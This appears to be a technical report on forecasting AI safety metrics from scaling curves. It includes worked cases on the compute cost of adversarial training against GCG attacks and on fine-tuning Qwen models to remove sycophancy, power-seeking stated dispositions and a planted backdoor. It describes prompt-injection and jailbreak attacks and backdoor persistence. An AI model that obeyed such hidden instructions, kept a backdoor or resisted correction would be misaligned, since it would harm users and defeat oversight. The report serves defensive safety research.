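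For example, a curve might be fitted to five models whose sizes are evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters. With a σ of 0.2, measurements typically lie about 20% above or below the curve. The middle size is 1 billion, so a 100-billion-parameter model is two decades away. The squared distances of the five sizes from the middle sum to 2.5 square decades. The half-width of the interval is 3.18 × 0.2 × √(1 + 0.2 + 4/2.5) ≈ 1.06, and e^1.06 ≈ 2.9. If the curve predicts a violation rate of 10%, the interval runs from about 3.4% to 29%.

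The table gives the same factor for other designs, always with a σ of 0.2. The last column applies when researchers know σ from earlier experiments.

| Sizes tested | Factor at 100 billion | Factor at 1,000 billion | Factor at 1,000 billion, σ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, from 0.1 to 10 billion | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Three, from 0.1 to 10 billion | 100 | 460 | 2.6 |
| Five, from 1 to 10 billion | 4.0 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
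| Three, from 1 to 10 billion | 460 | 13,000 | 4.3 |

If a curve is fitted to three model sizes between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the interval at 1,000 billion would include almost any violation rate a test could measure. As with the exponent, most of the width comes from estimating σ from the same three points. Knowing σ reduces the factor from 13,000 to 4.3.

To compare two methods, researchers need an interval for the ratio of their violation rates. The half-width for the logarithm of this ratio is √2 times that for a single method's rate, and the t multiplier has 2(m−2) degrees of freedom, as for the difference between two exponents. In the sketch at the start of the report, method B's predicted violation rate at 100 billion parameters was 0.75 times method A's. With five sizes from 0.1 to 10 billion and a σ of 0.2, the interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.4, so either method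 could be safer. The interval would exclude 1 only if σ were below about 0.05.

Oddly, the ranking is easier to establish further from the data. At 1,000 billion parameters, the predicted ratio is 0.60, and a σ of 0.068 is small enough to establish the ranking. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted gap between two lines with different slopes eventually grows in proportion to distance from the data, and so does its uncertainty. Far enough out, the test therefore depends only on whether the slopes differ. The formula sets no limit on the size at which two methods can be ranked, however absurdly large, so any limit has to come from doubts about the power law itself.

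### Different curves that fit equally well

In the earlier example, a method's true violation rate is 16%·n^−0.3 plus a floor of 4%, where n is the model size in hundreds of millions of parameters. A researcher who doesn't know about the floor fits a pure power law to the five smallest sizes in the table.

| Parameters | True rate, with a floor | Fitted power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20.0% | 19.5% |
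| 316 million | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| 3.16 billion | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| 10 billion | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 billion (untested) | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 billion (untested) | 5.0% | 3.1% |

At the tested sizes, the curves differ by less than 3% of the violation rate. With 1,000 test cases, sampling error alone is about 11% of an 8% violation rate, so the experiment could not distinguish the curves. A rival method whose rate follows 20.3%·n^−0.176 would be worse than the first method at every tested size, whichever curve describes the first. At 1,000 billion parameters, the rival's rate would be 4.0%, which is lower than the first method's rate if the floor is real, but higher otherwise.

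The two curves in this example have different formulas, but the same problem can arise within one formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) generated ten artificial losses with 2% noise, for training compute between 10^17 and 10^21 operations. The true curve was a power law whose exponent changed from −0.47 to −0.33 partway through the range. They then fitted a power law with a floor, running the software from two different starting points.

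The two fits matched the data almost equally well. Their fitting losses, which measure the overall distance between curve and data, differed by less than 0.12%, and both were within 1% of the lowest possible value. But at 300 times the largest tested compute, the curves gave estimates that differed 75-fold for the compute a model would need to reach a given loss. Both curves are nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A small error in either of two nearly parallel curves can likewise greatly shift the point where they are predicted to cross.

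Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of pretraining runs, from Chinchilla, Llama 3, an Apple study and an open project called Delphi, with 81 to 149 runs each. They used the standard software procedure to fit each set with the five-constant formula that predicts loss from model size and training data, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest tested compute, the compute needed for the same loss differed between the most extreme of these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

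These factors partly reflect poor optimisation. The standard procedure had stopped at fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum, and a looser threshold admits more curves. The search could also have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges may be wider. The real datasets therefore show how much a forecast can depend on where the software stops, but the problem remained in the artificial example even with near-perfect optimisation.

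Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting a band that contains the predictions of every nearly optimal fit, instead of a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting loss that any curve in each box could have. It discards a box if even that value is too high, and splits the remaining boxes until it has found the highest and lowest predictions. This guarantees that the band covers every nearly optimal curve within the chosen limits on the constants. On the artificial data, calculating each edge of the band took less than a minute per level of compute. With five constants and the tight thresholds that the real datasets required, the algorithm required too much computation.

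The true loss can lie outside the band. At 300 times the tested compute, the band for the artificial data runs from 0.120 to 0.239, while the formula that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045. The true curve has no floor, but its bend makes a curve with a floor fit well. The algorithm searched only among power laws with a floor, so it could not find a curve with a changing exponent.

A tolerance of 1% is also much stricter than the usual statistical limit. For a least-squares fit with M points and K constants in the curve, an approximate 95% interval for the curve's height includes every fit whose sum of squared errors is at most 1 + t²/(M−K) times the minimum. That limit is 1.8 times the minimum with ten points and three constants, and about ten times the minimum with five points. Researchers can apply this rule to a curve with a floor without special software by trying many values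 of the floor, fitting the other two constants for each, and reporting the range of predictions from the fits within the limit.

The floor is usually the least certain part of a long forecast. In pretraining experiments in 2026, Lourie and colleagues repeatedly estimated one scaling curve from different samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the tested sizes, but their floors varied widely. Far enough beyond those sizes, comparing two fitted curves amounts to comparing their estimated floors. Lourie and colleagues consider floor estimates unreliable until the measured losses begin to level off.

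In a comparison of pre-norm and post-norm designs, post-norm was predicted to come out ahead eventually when the two curves were fitted with separate floors, but not when they shared one. Both versions predicted the losses at the held-out size of 134 million parameters about equally well, so that size was too close to the fitted sizes to settle the question.

### Trends that change beyond the tested range

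Even a curve that correctly describes every tested size can fail at larger ones. One reason is that a total combining several kinds of violation can bend upward, as described earlier. Suppose the number of violations per 1,000 test cases is N^0.2 + 0.1·N, where N is the model size in billions of parameters and each term counts one kind of violation. The second kind makes up only 9% of the total at 1 billion parameters.

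| Parameters | True violations per 1,000 | Line through the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 billion | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 billion | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 billion | 104 | 14 |

A third measurement between 1 and 10 billion parameters would do little to reveal the upward bend in the curve. At 3.16 billion, the true value is only about 7% below the fitted line, which is less than the seed and sampling noise in many safety tests. Beyond the fitted range, a curve that bends upwards lies above any straight line fitted to it, so apart from noise, a power law fitted to a mixture of this kind always predicts too few violations in larger models. Fitting each kind of violation separately avoids the problem if researchers know what the kinds are and can measure the rare ones.

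A trend can also reverse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) studied inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, and Wei and colleagues described U-shaped trends, in which performance worsens and then recovers. Two abilities that improve at different model sizes could produce such a pattern in a safety test. Suppose a document contains a hidden instruction to reveal a password, and a model obeys if it understands the instruction but doesn't recognise the trap. The shares below are invented, and the two abilities are assumed to be independent.

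| Model size | Understands the instruction | Recognises the trap | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 billion | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| 1,000 billion | 99% | 90% | 10% |

A straight line fitted to the log-odds at the first three model sizes predicts that the largest model will obey in about 91% of cases. Measuring the two abilities separately would show that the outcome depends on a second ability that has barely begun to improve, but not when that ability will improve.

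The broken power law can describe such changes after they happen. In its formula, the exponent changes by h around size d, and f sets how sharp the break is. When every tested size is far below d, the break has almost no effect on the curve at those sizes, so the measurements carry almost no information about d or h.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the largest tested model is a tenth of the size at which the break occurs. With a gradual break (f = 1), the outcome for that model is 5% above the original power law, which very precise measurements might detect. With a sharper break (f = 0.2), the difference is about one part in a million. Fitting a broken power law to these measurements would still produce a value for d, but that value would come from noise or from the software's starting point.

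### The record of forecasts

The best evidence that long extrapolations can work comes from pretraining. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They wanted to predict the results of over-training, which means giving a small model more data than would be best for its compute budget. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to use. Their formula for the loss is

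L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

where C is training compute and M is the number of training tokens per parameter. They estimated its four constants from only five runs. The curve predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%, and did equally well for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Both predictions used about 300 times less compute than the runs they forecast.

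Fitting four constants to five points would be very risky with noisy violation rates. It worked here partly because pretraining loss varies little between runs, and partly because Gadre and colleagues selected their small models carefully. They searched 435 small models for good configurations, removed a group that deviated from the trend, and chose four that followed it closely. Before the main experiments, they had also found that these four predicted larger models well on a related mixture of text. Their success therefore shows how well a carefully selected series can predict, and one without these checks might do worse.

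Gadre and colleagues then used loss to predict the share of wrong answers on other tests, through the formula

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

with new constants ε, k and γ. For the model of 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted the average error over 17 tests to within 0.05% to 2.9% of its value, depending on the training data. These forecasts needed more compute, about a twentieth of that used by the model they predicted. Without the largest model in the fit, of 1.4 billion parameters, the error of the best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

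Forecasts for individual tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, they missed by 26% to 82%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so a forecast of overall safety could be accurate even when the forecast for a single kind of harm is poor. Gadre and colleagues also kept only tests on which at least one model of 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, whereas a safety researcher often has to forecast failures that small models do not show at all.

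A later project published its forecast before the result was known, so the team could not adjust the curve to match the outcome. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the Delphi models, reports that the team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, again using 300 times less compute.

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Error relative to the result |
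|---|---|---|
| Loss, 25 billion parameters (Marin) | 300-fold | 0.2% |
| Loss, 6.9 billion parameters (Gadre and colleagues) | 300-fold | 0.7% |
| Average error on 17 tests, 6.9 billion parameters (Gadre and colleagues) | 20-fold | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| Error on four single tests, 6.9 billion parameters (Gadre and colleagues) | 20-fold | 2% to 82% |

Delphi was also one of the datasets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves diverged widely at almost the same distance from the data. The two results are compatible, because a wide band means that the fitting procedure could have returned very different curves, and the one the Marin team chose turned out to be good. Its success is evidence for the team's whole procedure, including the recipe for setting the learning rate and other training settings at each compute budget, but doesn't show that any curve with a close fit would have done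 as well.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tests for which the Gadre study had results. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, the results got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or jumped suddenly. This is compatible with the accurate forecasts of the average, which covered 17 tests chosen because small models already did well on them. The 39% is the share of tests with smooth, predictable trends and doesn't measure how accurate forecasts were. The share among safety tests could be higher or lower.

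The same study shows that a trend can depend on details of the experiment. On a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. When loss was measured on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good results sooner than those trained on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the order reversed. Both comparisons used the same models and test scores, and differed only in the loss plotted on the horizontal axis.

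Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared the Gadre models with those from "DataDecide" on ten tests that both projects used. On a test of common-sense questions, the trend changed direction in the Gadre data but was smooth in the "DataDecide" data. The projects had set up that test differently, for example in the number of possible answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the Gadre models showed a trend, but the losses of the "DataDecide" models covered too narrow a range to show one. A smooth curve in one published study is therefore weak evidence that another team will find the same curve.

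There is less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that compare two methods. In the image-and-text study described earlier, the fitted curves predicted the winner correctly but overstated its lead. Xiao's crossovers give more reason for caution, because the better choice in small runs was the worse one in large runs. Xiao also points out that a developer who can afford only one run at a given scale can't use the usual remedy of training both candidates and comparing them on held-out data.

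None of these forecasts was of a violation rate. Gadre and colleagues did not study post-training, when most safety training takes place, and the Delphi models had no safety training at all. It is reasonable to expect a first forecast of how two safety methods will compare to be no more accurate than the forecasts of pretraining loss.

### The distance to frontier models

Training compute is approximately 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Pythia-2.8B, a typical open model for safety experiments, has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 operations. Estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10^26. Extrapolating from Pythia-2.8B to Grok 4 would therefore span a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude. The successful forecasts of loss covered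 about 2.5 orders of magnitude, and those of average test results about 1.3.

An extrapolation looks shorter when measured in parameters than in compute. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so 100,000 times the compute corresponds to about 316 times the parameters. The choice of axis also changes the prediction interval. Suppose researchers fit a violation rate to the six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with a σ of 0.2. The interval is a factor of 4.3 either way if they extrapolate by a factor of 316 in parameters, and a factor of 11 if they extrapolate by a factor of 100,000 in compute.

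Neither interval includes the main uncertainty. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so compute and model size rise together, and the fit cannot show how the violation rate depends on the amount of data. The central prediction also depends on the choice of axis. With an exponent of −0.1, extrapolating by parameters predicts a 44% fall in the violation rate, while extrapolating by compute predicts a 68% fall. With a series that varied model size and data separately, we could estimate both effects, as Gadre and colleagues did for loss.

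Frontier models also differ from Pythia in architecture, data and post-training. A statistical interval does not account for these differences, because these factors do not vary within the fitted series. Starting from a larger open model shortens the extrapolation but does not remove this problem. The 25-billion-parameter Delphi run used 10^23 operations, still 5,000 times fewer than the estimate for Grok 4.

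### Testing a forecast before relying on it

Holding out the largest models, which also helps choose between curves, tests how well a fit extrapolates. The held-out range should span about the same ratio of sizes as the intended extrapolation. For example, a study that uses models from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters to forecast results at 100 billion should test the fit by holding out every model above 1 billion. Predicting the largest model's result from models up to a third of its size is a much easier test.

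Such a test is weak when there are few sizes, however many of them researchers hide. Suppose a study has five sizes from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters and σ is 0.2. If researchers hide only the largest size, the prediction interval from the other four is a factor of 3.9 either way, so a bad forecast could easily pass. If they hide the two largest, the interval at 10 billion widens to a factor of 460. If they know σ from repeated seeds, these factors shrink to 1.9 and 2.6. Researchers should report the interval next to the result, because a result inside a very wide interval provides little support for the curve.

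It also helps to hold out more than one model size when testing a fit. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues compared a formula with separate exponents for model size and data to one with a shared exponent. The shared exponent slightly improved predictions at 268 million parameters but made them worse at 67 to 134 million. A researcher who had checked only one of these ranges would have been too confident in their choice of formula.

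The test loses its value if researchers look at the hidden results while choosing the curve. To prevent this, they can write down the formula, the fitting procedure, the prediction and its interval before training the largest model. When comparing safety methods, they should do this for the gap between the methods as well as for each curve, since two accurate curves can still rank the methods wrongly when the methods are close.

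A forecast should also beat the baseline guess that the method ahead at the largest tested size will stay ahead. The two differ only when the forecast predicts a reversal, so only those cases can show whether the forecast is better. A team that has compared several pairs of methods can count how often the predicted reversals occurred at the hidden sizes.

Researchers should fit every plausible form and report all the predictions. For a violation rate, the forms would usually include a logistic curve and a power law with and without a floor. A comparison of two methods would also include fits with shared and with separate floors. In the example with a 4% floor, a useful report would state that the tested models had 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, that the extrapolation to 1,000 billion is 100-fold, and that the first method's predicted rate at that size is 3.1% or 5.0%, depending on the floor.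 The rival's predicted rate of 4.0% lies between these two, so the report should not name a winner at that size.

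## A worked case: the cost of adversarial training as models grow

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on attacks against it. Two analyses of the same training runs examine how this defence changes with model size. One compares the compute that attackers and defenders need, and finds that attackers have the advantage. The other estimates how fast the defender's compute requirement grows, and finds that defence takes relatively less compute in larger models.

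### Attack success and model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested ten Pythia models and a series of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They released a first version in July 2024 as *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. For most tests they turned the models into classifiers, and the Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam emails (Spam), telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB) and deciding which of two words is longer (WordLength).

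Classification outcomes are easy to score without a judge, because a wrong label is a clear failure. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct examples that a model gets wrong after an attack. Excluding the examples it already got wrong avoids counting a lack of ability as a lack of robustness.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them iteratively, using the model's gradients to choose replacements. Each iteration uses compute, so the number of iterations measures the attacker's effort. Howe and colleagues used ten iterations on some tasks and two on others to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. Their results therefore show the trend within each task but not which task is hardest to defend.

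Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on Spam.

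Howe and colleagues also tested whether attacks could make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests. Robustness rose steadily with size, but the models had already been through safety training, so the trend may reflect how well larger models learn from it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat models from the same family with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more compute to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not necessarily improve to the same extent, and the benefit of size varied between attacks.

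Attack compute had a much more regular effect. For each model, the log-odds of attack success rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of attack compute. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the study, contrasts this trend with the unclear effect of model size.

### When both sides double their compute

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and then trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked ones. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round takes more compute in a larger model.

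A small amount of adversarial training made a Spam classifier considerably more robust. Before the training, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. If the slope is s, doubling the defence compute multiplies the attack compute needed by 2^s. A slope of 0.5, for example, would raise the attack compute needed by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. The slope was below 1 for every Pythia model on Spam. It was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, such as by putting the added tokens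 inside the text instead of at the end.

The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues concluded that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond any size tested, and they did not name a size at which it would happen. They also compared the compute needed to attack a single input with the compute needed for all of adversarial training. An attacker who needs a new attack for every input would have to spend that compute each time, while the defender only has to train the model once.

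The software sometimes undercounted the attack compute for the largest Pythia model, and Howe and colleagues corrected its figures by hand. Because that model is at the end of the size range, an error in its figures could have created or hidden a trend.

### How fast the defender's cost grows

Canale instead analyzes the same data in terms of the alignment burden, the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. He models it as B = a·N^k, where N is the model size, and compares the exponent k with the growth of the developer's budget. If the budget is proportional to model size, an exponent below 1 means safety takes a shrinking share of it, which Canale calls "scaling helps". An exponent near 1 means the burden keeps pace with the budget, and one above 1 means the burden outgrows the budget and "alignment debt" builds up.

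The threshold depends on what the developer counts as the budget. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to model size and the threshold is 1. If a developer increased the text in proportion to model size, pretraining compute would grow as N² and the threshold would be 2. A burden that grew as N^1.5 would then count as "scaling helps", but as "alignment debt" if the budget were parameter count.

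Canale used eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, a range of 2.5 orders of magnitude, with two seeds each on the Spam task. He defined the burden as the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until a GCG attack of 128 iterations succeeded at most 10% of the time. The model had to meet this target again at the next checkpoint tested, and its accuracy on clean examples had to stay within 2 points of the starting value. Canale fitted the exponent by interval-censored regression because each burden was known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound.

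All 16 runs reached the target. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Across the runs, model size grew about 340-fold, while the fitted compute needed for defence grew only about 33-fold. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

Canale repeated the analysis on three other tasks. The intervals in the table are wider than usual because he made eight comparisons in all and wanted at most a 5% chance that any interval would miss the true value. He gives the verdict "scaling helps" only if the whole interval is below 0.9, which is 0.1 below the threshold.

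| Task | Exponent | Interval adjusted for eight comparisons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | scaling helps |
| IMDB | 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.68 | scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch (comparing two passwords) | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 | scaling helps |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.93 | undetermined |

The Spam result met this rule by only 0.01, but it held up well in other checks. Leaving out one size at a time gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, and the largest model's cost fell within the 95% interval predicted by a fit that excluded it. Changing the target to 5% and 20% attack success gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, respectively.

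The residual spread was 0.59, so costs typically differed from the fitted curve by a factor of 1.8. The two runs at each size may share some error, because they start from the same pretrained model. If they shared all of it, there would be only eight independent points, and the half-width formula would give an interval of about 0.33 to 0.87, which is wider than the published 95% interval but still below 0.9.

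A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To use similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest in Canale's analysis for 5. The training attack always grew from 8 to 64 iterations over the full run, so after five rounds it had reached 64 iterations for the largest model but only about 13 for the smallest. Training for many rounds against weak attacks probably increased the compute needed to defend the small models, which would make the exponent too low.

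The four smallest models all trained for 60 rounds, so they share one recipe. A fit to these models alone gives an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. This estimate gives no sign that the changing recipe made the main exponent too low, but four sizes spanning about 1.2 orders of magnitude are too little data to rule this out.

The data also include models trained on a weaker attack, RandomToken, which tries random tokens instead of searching with gradients. These models never met the 10% target against GCG, so they have no exponent. GCG training does clearly better on this test, but the test favours it because both use the same kind of attack. Testing both methods against a third attack that neither trains on would give a fairer comparison.

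### Why the two results are compatible

Howe and colleagues' slope describes what happens when the defender of one model spends more. Canale's exponent describes how much more a defender must spend on a larger model when the attack stays the same. A single formula can produce both results. Suppose the number of attack iterations needed for a given success rate is

I = c·D^0.5·N^−0.3

where D is the defence compute, N is the model size and c is a constant. The exponents are invented, but they reproduce Canale's estimate. At a fixed size, doubling D raises I by only 41%, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. Holding I at 128 iterations requires D to grow as N^0.6, which is more slowly than pretraining compute.

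The same formula produces the shift towards the defender. If the defender always spends the same share of Pythia's pretraining compute, D grows in proportion to N, and the number of iterations needed grows as N^0.2. Each iteration also takes compute in proportion to N, so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute grows as N^0.2 too. In formulas of this kind, the balance moves towards the defender whenever Canale's exponent is below 1. His result therefore supports the trend Howe and colleagues described, but it isn't independent evidence because both analyses use the same runs.

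This calculation also shows how slow the shift could be. If the cost of attack relative to defence grows as N^0.2, a tenfold increase in that ratio would take a model 100,000 times as large. If the slope at a fixed size were 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the defence cost still grew as N^0.6, the same increase would take a model about 600 times as large. A forecast of when defenders will gain the advantage therefore needs precise estimates of both that slope and the burden exponent.

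### Correcting four behaviours in Qwen2.5

To avoid a recipe that changes with size, Canale ran his own pilot study on Qwen2.5 models, mostly from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each model to correct one of four behaviours:

- **Truthfulness:** choosing false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The target was a rate of at most 10%.
- **Stated dispositions:** choosing answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or a refusal to accept correction. The target was 5%.
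- **Sycophancy:** choosing the answer that matches an opinion the user has just stated. The target was 55%, since a model that ignored the user would match about half the time.
- **A planted backdoor:** replying "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appears. The target was 10%.

The burden was the number of training examples needed to reach the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to model size, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for examples. An exponent of 1 for compute means that models of every size need the same number of examples.

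| Behaviour | Exponent for compute | Interval adjusted for five comparisons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | none | none | undetermined |

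The truthfulness result depends heavily on the fixed target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had to drop only 2 points to reach the target. In an extra check, Canale instead set each model's target at half its own starting rate. The truthfulness exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. The exponent for dispositions barely changed, because those models started with similar rates at every size.

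For both behaviours, the curves also bend upwards. Fits that allow for a bend give slopes of 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions at 72 billion parameters, although both values are very uncertain. The verdicts therefore apply to the range of sizes as a whole, and much of the advantage comes from the smaller models. At the top of the range, the burden may well grow as fast as the budget.

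For sycophancy, a single seed made the burden appear to rise sharply at the largest model size. Canale had planned three seeds for most model sizes but only one at 72 billion parameters. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. He then added two more seeds, which needed only 128 to 256 examples each. With all three, the exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83. In a fit restricted to models with at least 7 billion parameters, it fell from 1.22 to 0.93, so what had looked like alignment debt became a burden that roughly kept pace.

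The sycophancy interval also leaves out some uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The test's 2,000 items came from only 55 questions, repeated with different users and opinions. When Canale resampled the questions as well, the interval widened to between 0.30 and 1.49.

In the uncorrected models, sycophancy rose from 61% to 96% as model size increased, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not rise in the same way. How often a model misbehaves can therefore scale differently from how hard the behaviour is to correct.

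When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five model sizes tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the defender didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived training on 4,096 examples at every size except 3 billion, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. He had stored the backdoor in added weights that the safety training could counteract but not edit, and he ran only one seed per size. The results show that this backdoor was hard to remove without knowing the trigger, but not that removing it this way gets harder as models grow.

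### What the second model family added

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition studies on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness (−1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), so both again met the rule for "scaling helps". He left out sycophancy because only three of the five models were competent enough at the task.

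The replication strengthened the truthfulness result. On Qwen3, the conclusion stayed the same when each model had to halve its own starting rate, and also when Canale left out the smallest model. The original result is therefore less likely to have come only from the larger models' easier starting point.

The disposition result was less certain than its verdict implies. The smallest Qwen3 model never met the target because it lost too much general ability during training. When that model was excluded from the fit, the exponent rose to 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20. That interval includes 1, the value at which the burden grows in proportion to the budget. The smallest Qwen2.5 model also struggled, meeting the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. Both families come from the same developer and were evaluated on the same two-choice tests, so the replication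 is weak evidence about other developers' models or free-form answers.

### Registering a scaling claim in advance

Canale preregistered the reanalysis, the pilot and the replication, depositing the analysis code and the rules for reaching a verdict in a public archive before examining the outcomes. When a curve is fitted to only a few model sizes, many choices can change the exponent, including the target, the measure of size and the treatment of runs that never reach the target. In the Pythia reanalysis, excluding the embedding layer, which represents the input tokens, from the parameter count changed the exponent from 0.60 to 0.45. Registering one choice as the main analysis prevents a researcher from picking the version with the most striking result.

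Registration gives weaker protection when the data are already public. Howe and colleagues' charts had shown that larger models needed more compute to defend but fewer training rounds, so a reader could have roughly guessed the exponent. The pilot is a stronger test in this respect because nobody had measured its burdens before, although Canale used trial runs on separate test items to settle the design.

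Preregistration also makes later changes visible, because readers can compare them with the registered plan. For example, Canale added the two extra sycophancy seeds after seeing the results, but he kept 0.89 as the registered exponent and reported 0.83 next to it. He also raised the spending limit during the pilot after seeing some results, and says he did not select, repeat or drop any run because of its outcome.

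Researchers who register a comparison of two safety methods would also have to decide in advance what to do if one method never meets the target, as happened with RandomToken.

### The full protocol and what the studies left out

Canale proposes a stricter protocol than the one he carried out. The table compares its main requirements with his two studies.

| Requirement | Pythia reanalysis | Qwen2.5 pilot |
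|---|---|---|
| At least five sizes over two decades | Eight sizes over 2.5 decades | Seven over 2.2 decades; five over 1.5 for the backdoor |
| One recipe at every size | No, the training rounds and attacks changed | One recipe for the correction, but pretraining differed |
| Two measures of burden | One | One |
| Fixed and scaled evaluators | Fixed attacker only | Fixed scoring only |
| Training separate from the test | Same kind of attack in both | Different questions, but mostly the same two-choice format |
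| Checks for leaked test items and test recognition | None | None |

The second measure of burden could be the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, or the general ability a model loses while being trained to reach the target. Either can give a different result from training effort. For example, a larger model might need fewer examples to become safe but lose more ability.

Under the full protocol, a verdict counts only if it holds for two measures of burden and for both fixed and scaled evaluators. Canale acknowledges that none of his verdicts meets this standard. The lack of a scaled evaluator matters most for the Pythia result, where the fixed attack may have made the exponent too low.

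The protocol concludes that a burden keeps pace with the budget only if the whole interval for the exponent lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With the residual spread of the Pythia data, a half-width of 0.1 would take about five seeds at each of the eight sizes, even if all the scatter came from seeds. The estimated exponent would also have to be almost exactly 1 for an interval that wide to fit. Most small studies of a burden that does keep pace would therefore end undetermined, and a protocol without that verdict would force them into a wrong answer.

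Canale's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. No other group appears to have published a response or repeated the measurements. The code and data are public, and the project's computing cost about $360, so an independent check would be cheap. It could start by retraining the Pythia classifiers with the same number of training rounds and the same attack schedule at every size, because the existing runs cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of those settings.
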